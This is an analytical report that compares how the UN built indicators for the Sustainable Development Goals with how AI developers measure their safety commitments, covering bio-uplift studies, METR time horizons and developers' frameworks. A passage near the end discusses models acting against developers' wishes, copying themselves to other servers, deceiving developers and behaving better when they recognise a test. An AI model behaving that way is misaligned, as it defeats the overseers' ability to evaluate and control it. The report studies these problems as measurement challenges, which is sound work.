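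The partial deletion was in an indicator on whether children under five are developing normally. There was no agreed method for measuring this in children younger than two, so the group removed that age range and kept the rest of the indicator.

Only one target, 11.c, ended up with no indicator. It concerns helping the poorest countries construct sustainable buildings with local materials. The group consulted agencies repeatedly but found no substitute, so it encouraged countries to monitor the target "in whatever way they can identify".

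### What the deadline did

The group approved 21 methods in 2017. The number of Tier III indicators then fell by 24 in 2018 and by another 24 in 2019. Approvals hardly sped up as the deadline approached, which suggests that it wasn't driving the technical work. It may still have helped to keep agencies working, since the pace might otherwise have slowed, especially once the easier indicators were done. Its clearest effect was to force the group to decide what to do about the 17 indicators that were stuck. In nearly every case, the group chose either to measure something else or to drop the indicator without a replacement.

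The 17 were not always the indicators that sound hardest to measure. According to the IAEG-SDGs, the SDGs led to new international standards for measuring violence against children and deaths in armed conflict. But nine of the 17 were about money or other support, such as government spending that benefits the poor, or aid for sustainable buildings. Adding up money is technically simple, but it is hard to agree which spending counts as "pro-poor" or "sustainable", and the governments that give or receive the money may well prefer different answers.

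Another five of the 17 came from the climate goal, and two of these also concern money. The group had paused work on that goal's Tier III indicators until a round of UN climate negotiations finished in December 2018. That left 15 months to develop methods, run pilots and get approval.

Having a custodian mattered. In 2016, IISD listed four indicators that had no custodian. The one on sustainable fisheries had reached Tier I by May 2019, with both a method and enough data. Two others also got methods. The fourth, on spending that benefits women and the poor, was among the 17. But a custodian was not enough where people could not agree on what a term meant, as UNWTO's 25 years of work on "sustainable tourism" illustrate.

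Slow, expensive pilots therefore seem to have delayed many indicators without causing most of them to be dropped. AI developers can largely avoid this delay because they don't need to persuade governments in five regions to test a method. They have no such advantage when a word is undefined or nobody is responsible for developing a measure, and those problems account for much of what the UN had to drop.

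## Once a method existed, were the targets measured?

Many targets were not measured well enough to show progress. By March 2020 every indicator left in the SDG framework had an agreed method, but on several subjects most countries still have too little data to show whether things are getting better or worse. Some other indicators have plenty of data but measure something different from their target.

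The number of indicators in Tier I rose from 130 at the end of 2020 to 165 in November 2025, while the number in Tier II, which have a method but not enough data, fell from 97 to 61. The IAEG-SDGs' November 2025 count also included 8 indicators with parts in different tiers. The IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026) gives the same counts for March 2026.

### What the coverage figures count

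The UN also publishes other figures on SDG data, some of which look much worse. They differ mainly because they apply different tests.

| Figure | What it counts | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Tier I | Indicators for which countries regularly produce data, covering at least half of the countries and half of the population in every relevant region | 165 of 234 (71%) |
| Good coverage | Indicators that the UN considers well covered | Almost 70% |
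| Trend data | Countries with at least two data points since 2015, averaged over a goal's indicators | Below 30% for four goals, above 80% for energy |
| Assessed targets | Targets for which the UN can judge worldwide progress | 139 of 169 (82%) |

The United Nations' *Funding data and statistics*, a chapter of its 2025 progress report, reports that one third of indicators had "good coverage" in 2016 and almost 70% had it in 2025, but gives no threshold for the term. Both figures are close to the share of indicators in Tier I at the time, so "good coverage" and Tier I probably have much the same criteria.

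The trend test is stricter because it counts a country only if it has measured the same thing at least twice since 2015. The four goals below 30% are gender equality, cities, climate, and peace and justice. The IAEG-SDGs puts data availability for the gender goal at 57.4% if a single data point from any year is enough. So about half of the existing data on gender equality can show where a country stood at one moment but not whether it has improved since 2015.

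The UN's own publications describe the trend figure inconsistently. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) states in its text that fewer than a third of the indicators in these areas have sufficient trend data, but its chart shows a proportion of countries. The United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) describes the figure as a weighted average across indicators. These measures can give different results. If a goal has four indicators and 28% of countries have trend data for each, the average is 28%, but no indicator has trend data for most countries.

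The count of assessed targets is the most generous of the four because it requires only a global trend. International agencies combine the national figures, often adjust them to make them comparable, and estimate the missing ones, as the United Nations' *Note to the reader* (2026) explains. The UN can therefore assess a target globally even when many governments do not know how their own country is doing. In 2026 it found that 36% of the 139 targets were on track or making moderate progress, 49% were making little or no progress, and 15% had fallen below their 2015 level. It could not assess the other 30 targets.

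### Why the data did not follow

The funding shortfall that had made the pilots difficult also limited data collection. The IAEG-SDGs cites two early warnings about the cost. In 2015, Espey and colleagues estimated that monitoring the SDGs would cost $1 billion a year. In 2016, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data estimated that 144 low- and middle-income countries would need $2.8 to $3 billion a year until 2023 to produce the Tier I and Tier II indicators alone. It left out the Tier III indicators, presumably because nobody could estimate the cost of surveys that had not yet been designed. The IAEG-SDGs concedes that these estimates did not necessarily influence which indicators it chose.

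International support for statistics grew from $586 million in 2015 to $875 million in 2022, a rise of about 50% after inflation. The 2022 total is still less than a third of the 2016 estimate, although governments also pay for some of the work.

The support also depended on very few donors. In 2022, nine donors provided about 70% of the money, and the United States alone provided 14%. In February 2025 the US government abruptly stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, a program of household surveys in developing countries, and the program was suspended. According to the United Nations, custodian agencies had used its data for 39 SDG indicators. One was the indicator on access to basic services, which had started without a custodian agency and got more than half of its data points since 2015 from these surveys. The program had also supplied 70% of the data points on sexual violence.

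Lack of money is only part of the explanation, because some governments would rather not have the numbers. The IAEG-SDGs found that the SDGs gave statisticians political cover to measure corruption and bribery, which many countries had avoided doing. But it also found continued resistance to measuring inequality and subsidies, where governments may deliberately limit the data to control what the public hears.

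The tier system may have given some countries an excuse not to report on subjects with poor data coverage. Adams and Judd (2018) described this worry in *The Ups and Downs of Tiers*, a briefing for Global Policy Watch, a civil society project that follows the UN. In response, the expert group looked for Tier II indicators that were nearly ready and moved 19 of them up to Tier I in 2017. In the same review, it moved at least 11 indicators down from Tier I to Tier II, including those on child marriage, human trafficking and bribery. Adams and Judd thought that some countries lacked the technical capacity to measure these subjects, while others, especially on gender, did not consider them a priority.

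Some methods were also too demanding. To measure whole targets, the expert group (IAEG-SDGs) accepted indicators that had many sub-indicators or needed long new survey modules. It reports that many of these still have data gaps or rely on proxies, years after the methods were agreed.

Governments had also asked for the figures to be broken down, where relevant, by income, sex, age, race, ethnicity, migration status, disability and location. This quickly becomes expensive. In a country where 4% of people belong to an ethnic minority, a survey of 5,000 people would include about 200 of them. Splitting those 200 by sex and into two age groups leaves around 50 people in each group, which is too few to detect anything but a very large change. The statistical office must then run a much bigger survey or leave the minority out of its results. Although every indicator officially has a method, there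 is still no international standard for counting some groups, such as undocumented migrants.

The IAEG-SDGs does not estimate how much of the gap each cause explains, and the causes overlap. For example, a ministry that dislikes a subject can say it has no budget for the survey. But a general shortage of money would not by itself produce such a large difference between energy, where trend data is above 80%, and gender equality, where it is below 30%. Part of the difference is probably that asking people about violence or unpaid work costs more than collecting figures that power companies already have. Political priorities matter too. The IAEG-SDGs calls political will the most decisive factor and finds that countries are more willing to pay for statistics they plan to use.

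### Illicit financial flows

All three causes appear in the history of indicator 16.4.1, the total value of illicit money flowing into and out of countries. It belongs to a target to "significantly reduce" these flows by 2030. Its custodians are UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The indicator covers the profits of drug trafficking and other crimes, as well as tax evasion, aggressive tax avoidance and false invoices in trade.

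False invoicing shows why illicit financial flows are hard to measure. Suppose a company exports copper worth $100 million but declares $70 million, and the buyer pays the remaining $30 million into a foreign account. No single office has a record of the whole transaction, because customs has the declared value, the tax authority has the declared profit, and a bank, possibly abroad, has the payment. UNCTAD's *Illicit financial flows* lists the obstacles that countries have met, including confidentiality rules and a lack of data-sharing agreements between agencies.

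The custodians of indicator 16.4.1, on illicit financial flows, started in 2017 without an agreed concept of what to count. In *SDG indicator 16.4.1 Illicit Financial Flows*, Angela Me and Bojan Nastav reported to the expert group in October 2024 that the custodians had launched a conceptual framework in October 2020 and that the UN Statistical Commission had endorsed it in March 2022. The indicator was still in Tier III in early 2018, and Tier III was empty by March 2020, so the expert group must have accepted its method at least seven months before the custodians launched the framework. The group had presumably seen drafts and early pilot results, but it was evidently being generous when it classed the indicator as having a method.

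UNODC released the first estimates in 2023. By October 2024, published data existed for nine countries: Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Colombia, Ecuador, the Maldives, Mexico, Myanmar, Nepal and Peru. These data covered only drug trafficking, migrant smuggling and human trafficking, so they were not a total for any country.

The figures on tax and trade have taken longer. UNCTAD once expected many countries in Africa and Asia to report them by the end of 2023. In 2024, Me and Nastav expected the first official estimates in 2025. In a 2025 account, UNCTAD still called the estimates experimental, although 14 countries had tested the methods. The preliminary results suggest that these flows are worth measuring, since in many of the African pilot countries they equalled 5% to 30% of official trade in goods.

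UNCTAD and its partners have trained more than 2,000 experts, and over 40 countries have asked for training, tools or guidance. The UN General Assembly has urged all its members to report. But at most a few dozen countries are involved, so there is no global baseline for 2015, and a reliable global total by 2030 is very unlikely. The indicator therefore could not show a reduction in these flows even if governments achieved one.

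### Indicators that measure something else

An indicator can also have a method and good data but reveal little about its target. AI developers should probably worry about this more than missing data. A company can test its own model without waiting for dozens of governments to run surveys, but it can easily choose a test that measures the wrong thing.

In *Eyes on the data* (2024), the political scientist Wiegand Koerber examined this problem at the University of Halle in Germany. Koerber first looked for disputed indicators in material from the Statistical Commission's 2021 to 2023 sessions, including video recordings, and in submissions to the 2020 review of the framework. Koerber coded the statements in this material, separating complaints about particular indicators from complaints about how agencies collect and check data, and then compared the 2023 wording of the indicators with the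 wording of the targets.

Some indicators are a very poor match for their targets. Target 17.6 is to improve international cooperation on science and technology, partly through a global mechanism for sharing technology. Its indicator is the number of fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people. The official justification is that the internet "can help foster" cooperation. It can, but subscriptions could double even if governments cancelled all their joint research programs.

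Target 5.b is to use technology to promote women's empowerment, and its indicator is the share of people who own a mobile phone, by sex. Phone ownership is related to empowerment, since a woman with her own phone can call for help or open a bank account without asking her husband. But the figure would also rise if handsets became cheaper. The indicator reached Tier I in 2017, which Adams and Judd linked to the participation of phone companies, which supplied data. These companies keep data on their subscribers, but no similar database exists for women's empowerment.

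Koerber argues that in other cases the indicator changes the meaning of the target. Target 8.9 is to promote sustainable tourism that creates jobs and supports local culture. In 2020 the UN deleted the indicator on sustainable tourism jobs, which left only tourism's share of GDP. Building huge hotels on a protected beach would then have improved a government's score.

One of Koerber's less convincing examples is target 7.b, on expanding energy infrastructure in developing countries, which is tracked by renewable energy capacity per person. That indicator leaves out much of the target, such as whether the electricity reaches villages, but it measures something the target asks for. Koerber also wrote that the indicator on illicit financial flows had no method, but it had one by 2022.

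The study cannot show how common these mismatches are. Koerber chose examples to illustrate types of problem and started from material containing complaints, so the bad cases were likely to stand out. Koerber acknowledges that subjects with solid data, such as poverty, have few such problems. The broader thesis, that the reliance on indicators helps explain why the SDGs will probably fail, remains largely untested. Testing it would require comparing progress between targets with good indicators and targets with bad ones.

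A good number can also be hard to interpret. The United Nations now scores sustainable agriculture, the subject on which a national statistician and a ministry official could not agree, and gave the world 3.3 out of 5 for 2024. That single score cannot show which of the target's several aims the world is missing.

### The UN's own verdict

The IAEG-SDGs concluded in its 2026 review that the indicator framework was "on balance, a major achievement". It said the pressure to track the SDGs had sped up the development of international standards. The global database grew from 330,000 records in 2016 to more than 3 million in 2025. The group recommended that governments keep the framework for whatever follows the SDGs, but with fewer indicators and with clear, quantifiable targets that statisticians help to write from the start.

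The claim that the SDGs sped up the development of standards is the stronger part of this case. Without the goals, two UN agencies probably would not have spent five years getting the world's chief statisticians to agree on how to count illicit money.

The database grew tenfold partly because the number of indicators rose from 115 in 2016 to 233 in 2026, which would have roughly doubled its size even if the number of records per indicator had stayed the same. The average number of records per indicator also rose almost fivefold, from roughly 2,900 to 13,700. Part of that increase is new information from more countries, but the total also grows whenever another year passes or an agency splits an existing figure by age and sex. The IAEG-SDGs warns that the pressure to produce data often put volume ahead of quality and usefulness.

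Many of the 26 members of the task team that wrote the review had helped to build the framework, so they were not neutral. They were still fairly frank about its faults, and an annex with the international agencies' views is franker. According to the annex, the aim of measuring every target "proved unrealistic", and agencies and countries sometimes argued about tiers because the expert group had applied its criteria inconsistently.

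### No new indicators without a method

The expert group acted on some of these lessons in 2025, when it held the second and last comprehensive review of the framework. It refused to consider any new indicator that would have been in Tier III. It also required proposals to have sufficient global data, allowed changes only in exceptional cases, and required the framework to stay about the same size. The 2020 review had already required new indicators to have a method, so the 2025 review tightened an existing rule.

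With five years left, there was little alternative. Work on the indicator for illicit financial flows took six years to produce its first estimates. An indicator started in 2025 at the same pace would produce its first data in 2031, a year after the goals expire.

The 2025 rule is also an admission that the 2015 approach took more time than anyone had planned. The IAEG-SDGs now calls the missing methods a major early obstacle and recommends defining methods from the outset. But applying the 2025 rule in 2015 would have removed more than a third of the first indicators, so it does not follow that the UN should have done so.

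A rule like this can also keep bad indicators in use. Adams and Judd describe how the UN revised an indicator on labor rights. The original counted how many international labor conventions a country had ratified, which is easy to look up but reveals little about how employers treat their workers. The new version assessed whether the country complied with labor rights. It was much closer to the target, but there was no agreed way to measure it yet, so the expert group put it in Tier III. Under the 2025 rule, the group would have had to reject the new version and go on counting ratifications.

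## Which AI safety commitments lack an agreed measure, and why?

The UN sorts Sustainable Development Goal indicators into tiers by asking whether the concept is clear, whether there is an internationally established method for measuring it, and whether countries regularly produce the data. The same questions work for AI safety commitments, with developers in place of countries. By this test, every major promise in AI developers' safety frameworks belongs in Tier III, the tier for indicators that have no established method.

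Developers broadly agree on which risks to watch. METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Eleven cover biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks, counting one that mentions only malware. Six cover the automation of AI research, three cover misalignment or loss of control (roughly, a model acting against its developers' wishes), and two cover manipulation.

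In their frameworks, developers also promise two outcomes that are not capabilities. Eleven frameworks describe how the developer will protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Developers also promise to limit the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Anthropic has described the goal as "acceptable levels" of risk, and OpenAI promises that risks will be "sufficiently minimized".

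The table gives answers to the three questions for each of these seven promises. The answers are our own judgment, since no official body classifies AI commitments this way.

| Subject of the promise | Clear concept? | Agreed method? | Regular results from most developers? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Mostly | No | Partly | Large developers share a core threshold but no definition of "significant" help. Each chooses its own tests. |
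| Cyberattack ability | Mostly | No | Partly | OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical using benchmark scores and expert assessments, with no cut-off that other developers share. |
| Automation of AI research | Partly | No | No | Anthropic had to clarify whether its threshold meant faster progress or more productive researchers. |
| Acting against developers' wishes | No | No | No | Few frameworks cover it, and related terms range from deceiving developers to copying itself onto other servers. |
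| Large-scale manipulation | No | No | No | Two frameworks name it. Developers have no shared line between persuasion and manipulation. |
| Security against theft by a given attacker | Yes | No | No | Most frameworks promise it, but nobody can hire the strongest attackers to test it. |
| "Acceptable" remaining risk | No | No | No | Frameworks mostly use words such as "sufficiently" instead of a number, and estimates of the risk are very uncertain. |

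All seven are in Tier III, while only about a third of the SDG indicators started there, because the UN was classifying indicators and most AI developers have gone straight from a target to a collection of tests without choosing an indicator. Some individual tests would qualify for a higher tier. LAB-Bench, a public set of fixed-answer questions about practical biology research that developers commonly use, would probably be in Tier I or II. But according to METR, only two of the twelve companies, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores in their frameworks. The others have been reluctant to tie their commitments to a score, partly because a score is hard to connect to actual danger.

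### Biology has a shared threshold but no shared measure

Biology is the best example of developers converging. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the biology thresholds of six member companies in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It found slight variations on a single question, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon, compared with other resources. The companies' wording in May 2025 differed in the details:

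| Company | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | "material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | "significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "significantly assist" | Not stated in the threshold |
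| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Microsoft | People with, for example, a science education | "meaningful uplift" | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI | People with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

The last column can change the result of a test. In an invented example, 4% of novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 8% with everything freely available today, and 10% with a new model. The model makes success two and a half times as likely as it was with the 2021 tools, but only a quarter more likely than it is with today's.

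The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both baselines. If developers always compare a new model with current tools, each model may seem to add little danger even as the total grows. Comparing it with the tools available in a fixed year prevents this, but that comparison becomes less relevant as the world changes. For example, if would-be attackers can already get most of the help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects few people.

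Some developers use a rival's model as the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in planning how to make a dangerous virus. This is a reasonable way to test whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. But a model could pass that test and still exceed OpenAI's threshold, which compares it with the tools available in 2021.

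The Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous, that developers must use their own judgment, and that it is still unclear what combination of evidence shows a model has reached the threshold. The wordings have not simply moved closer together since then. By December 2025, Google DeepMind had replaced its threshold with one about uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The new threshold adds a baseline, but expected harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how many would die, and no test of a model can measure either number.

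Even so, the AI companies have largely agreed on whose abilities matter and what those people must not be able to do, whereas the diplomats agreed on the word "sustainable" without defining it. A committee could probably settle on a baseline and a numerical threshold within months. Showing that a model above that threshold is dangerous would be much harder.

### From a test score to real harm

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common kinds of assessment. Developers can compare a new model's scores with those of an earlier model they already consider safe. They can test whether the new model supplies a skill that experts think most attackers lack. Or they can ask people to carry out a harmless simulation of a large part of an attack, with and without the model.

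Comparing scores is quick, but it cannot clear a model that is more capable than any earlier one. Testing a particular skill works only if experts are right about what stops attackers. The simulation requires the fewest assumptions but is the slowest and most expensive.

Two studies from February 2026 produced very different results with AI models of the same generation, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based problems, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a real laboratory. Both compared novices who had AI models and the internet with novices who had only the internet.

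| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Work | Eight sets of questions, design problems and coding tasks | Five hands-on tasks that together modeled how to make a virus |
| Main result | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate | 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without it |

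In the computer-based study, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them. In the laboratory, however, four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. A developer who saw only the computer-based study might conclude that AI had turned beginners into specialists.

The two main results measure different things. Someone can choose the right answer about a procedure but still contaminate the cells. The laboratory participants also had to pick the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and nobody taught them how to use the equipment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review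 that compares the two studies, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

But the laboratory trial does not show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks were so difficult that hardly anyone in either group finished them, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

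The researchers therefore also looked at partial progress. On 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it. They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered people's chances of success or more than doubled them. Even if OpenAI had defined "meaningful" as a 50% increase, this trial could not have shown whether the models had reached that level.

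The trial also showed that expert assumptions can be unreliable. The researchers expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the people without AI managed it. A developer who assumed this skill was the main obstacle for attackers would have tested the wrong thing.

Most other studies with human participants are much smaller, and Zhang and colleagues noted that some earlier ones included only 8 to 10 people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison of such studies, reports that Anthropic found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4, but no evidence of uplift in a laboratory study with eight participants. The choice of task may matter as much as the model, and a trial with eight people can detect only a very large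 effect.

Reflection's trial of Beam, nine months after the two larger studies, was again small. Participants wrote plans, and assessors checked each one for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection used the trial as one input to its assessment of Beam's biological risk, and said it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

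Even a large, clear laboratory result would not measure how much AI increases the risk of an attack. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask them to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to do both without getting caught, then release the weapon. An attack could fail at any of these stages even if AI had made the laboratory work easy, so a 1.4-fold uplift in the laboratory does not mean 1.4 times as many attacks.

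### When a low score means a weak test

Testers can also underestimate a model because the people using it use it poorly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices must sometimes have asked poor questions or overruled good answers. More practised users could probably have got more help from the same models.

Hong and colleagues saw similar signs. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and some hardly used it. 40% never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images and a picture of the cells might have helped. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone was not enough, though better use might have been.

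Developers are left to decide whose performance to measure. A trial with ordinary beginners estimates what a typical novice could do, but a safety commitment may need to cover the most capable novice among millions of users, or one who downloads a tool someone else built around the model. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities during tests.

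Refusals also make capability harder to measure. If a model declines to answer a dangerous question, the tester learns how well the safeguard works but not what the model knows. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on one set of virology tasks, so those scores may understate what the models could do. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues used models without the safety filters that normally block such requests. Both choices are defensible, but they measure different things, and a capability threshold usually calls for testing without filters.

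### AI research and the tests that models outgrow

In AI research, developers have plenty of data, but models keep becoming too capable for the tests to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the best-known indicator, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

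The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had earlier estimated that they doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and it repeated that estimate in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

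AI capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model succeeds on nearly all of them, the test can show that it is very capable but not how capable. METR then has to create longer tasks and find people to do them.

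This quickly becomes expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow in a year from 27 hours to around 270, or nearly seven working weeks. A comparable set of human attempts would then cost around ten times as much.

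Results in laboratory biology also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models and specialized biology tools were already available. They warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This is a problem for safety commitments because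 their thresholds are usually set as levels, which are less certain than the trend.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale do not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer wrote "ten times the current time horizon" into a commitment, the amount of progress this meant would depend on the time horizon at that point.

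The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. METR included some that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relayed the results from MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the measured acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, which lets developers train models more effectively. Models are also improving on tasks that are harder to score, according to Kinniment and colleagues, but it is harder to tell how fast.

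The gap between tests and everyday work could be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. Naam reported that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure these horizons itself. But a threshold for automating research concerns the messy work inside companies, so even a much smaller gap would matter.

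### Measuring the speed of research directly

METR has also tried to measure how much AI speeds up researchers. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

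This is a promising design because another team could repeat it, and random assignment makes it less likely that the better researchers all had the better model. But the result covers one task and compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast the same people would have worked without AI. Faster work on one program also doesn't mean that a whole company makes faster progress, because that also depends on computing power and choosing the right experiments.

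To assess a whole company, METR had to rely on internal evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the range around that estimate was roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the expected rate of progress, so the range runs from well below a doubling to well above it.

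METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the assessment or check how METR weighed the evidence, though the reason for secrecy may be a good one. METR's assessment is probably the most thorough of its kind, but it would not meet the UN's requirement to document a method fully.

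### The same threshold under different rules

Developers who agree on a threshold can still measure it differently. According to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the Seoul commitments and California's SB 53 require evaluation without specifying what counts as valid evidence. Developers therefore have considerable freedom to choose the questions, the scoring method, the cut-off and which results to report. Suppose a grader rates a model's answers from 1 to 5 for how much they would help an attacker. One company might count answers rated 3 or more as dangerous and report that 40% are dangerous, while another counts only those rated 4 or more and reports 15% for the same answers (these figures are invented).

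Some companies deliberately avoid fixed cut-offs. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while understanding of AI risk is still developing. This is reasonable, because models are improving so quickly that a fixed score can become meaningless within months. But flexibility also makes it easier for a company to raise its standard of proof when a result is inconvenient.

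Outside checks are weak as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for third-party validation of its risk models, because only an internal group approves them. These risk models describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, so they determine where the threshold should be. The tests are often specific to one developer or one capability. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common testing framework, points out that nobody can combine them into a single profile of a model's dangers. Two models rated "High" by different companies may therefore not be equally dangerous.

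For cyberattacks, a test method may be easier to agree on. A tester can build an isolated copy of a network and check whether the model breaks in, so the test is often harmless and success obvious. But someone has to decide how closely the copy must resemble a well-defended company's network, how much human help to allow, and how many successes are too many. These decisions evidently still require judgment, since OpenAI needed experts as well as benchmark scores to rate Astra.

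### Promises with less to measure

A model's tendency to act against its developers' wishes is harder to test than an ability. Testers can check whether a model can copy itself to another server by instructing it to try. They learn much less from this test about whether it would do so uninstructed, which might happen once in a million conversations or only in situations nobody thought to test. Models may also recognize a test and behave better than in real use. Developers also have not agreed on which behavior matters most, so a method for detecting deception would cover only part of the commitment.

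Manipulation is hard to measure partly because it is hard to define. A model that persuades people to get vaccinated and one that persuades them to stay home on election day may use the same techniques. A tester can measure how far people's opinions move after a conversation, but someone must then decide which changes are harmful. Small effects are also hard to detect. A trial with a few hundred people would miss an effect that moves one voter in a thousand, yet an effect of that size could decide a close national election.

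Security against theft has a clearer meaning. A developer can promise that a criminal gang, or a foreign intelligence agency, could not steal its model's weights. It can hire people to try, and the promise is false if they succeed, but a failed attempt shows only that those people could not do it with the time and tools they had. Intelligence agencies do not offer their best methods for such tests, so the evidence is weakest for the attackers that matter most. Developers can list their protections, such as limits on who has access, but like the SDG indicators that count whether a country has a policy, such a list does not show whether the protections work.

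"Acceptable" risk is probably the hardest of the seven to measure. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct way to set a limit, because they state how likely or severe a harm is allowed to be, but difficult to apply reliably. To use invented figures, if one to ten groups a year would use a model to attempt a biological attack, and each attempt would have a 0.1% to 1% chance of success, the expected rate would be between one successful attack every thousand years and one every ten years. That is a hundredfold range, and estimates of how many people would die add further uncertainty.

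Better tests could narrow the range for the chance of success, and perhaps intelligence services could do the same for the number of attempts. But no test can determine how much risk is acceptable. The diplomats left a similar question open when they promised to "substantially reduce" bribery. With AI, the developer that profits from releasing the model usually decides how much risk is acceptable, while most of the people who would bear the risk have no part in the decision.

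## What have developers done when a commitment fell due and the measure was missing?

Developers have responded in four ways. In some cases they applied the promised safeguard without knowing whether the model needed it. In others they decided the condition for the safeguard had not been met, rewrote the commitment, or relied on their own judgement instead of a test. Most of the well-documented cases come from Anthropic, probably because it publishes its old policies and a log of changes. Companies that explain less may have done worse.

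### The promise to define the next level in time

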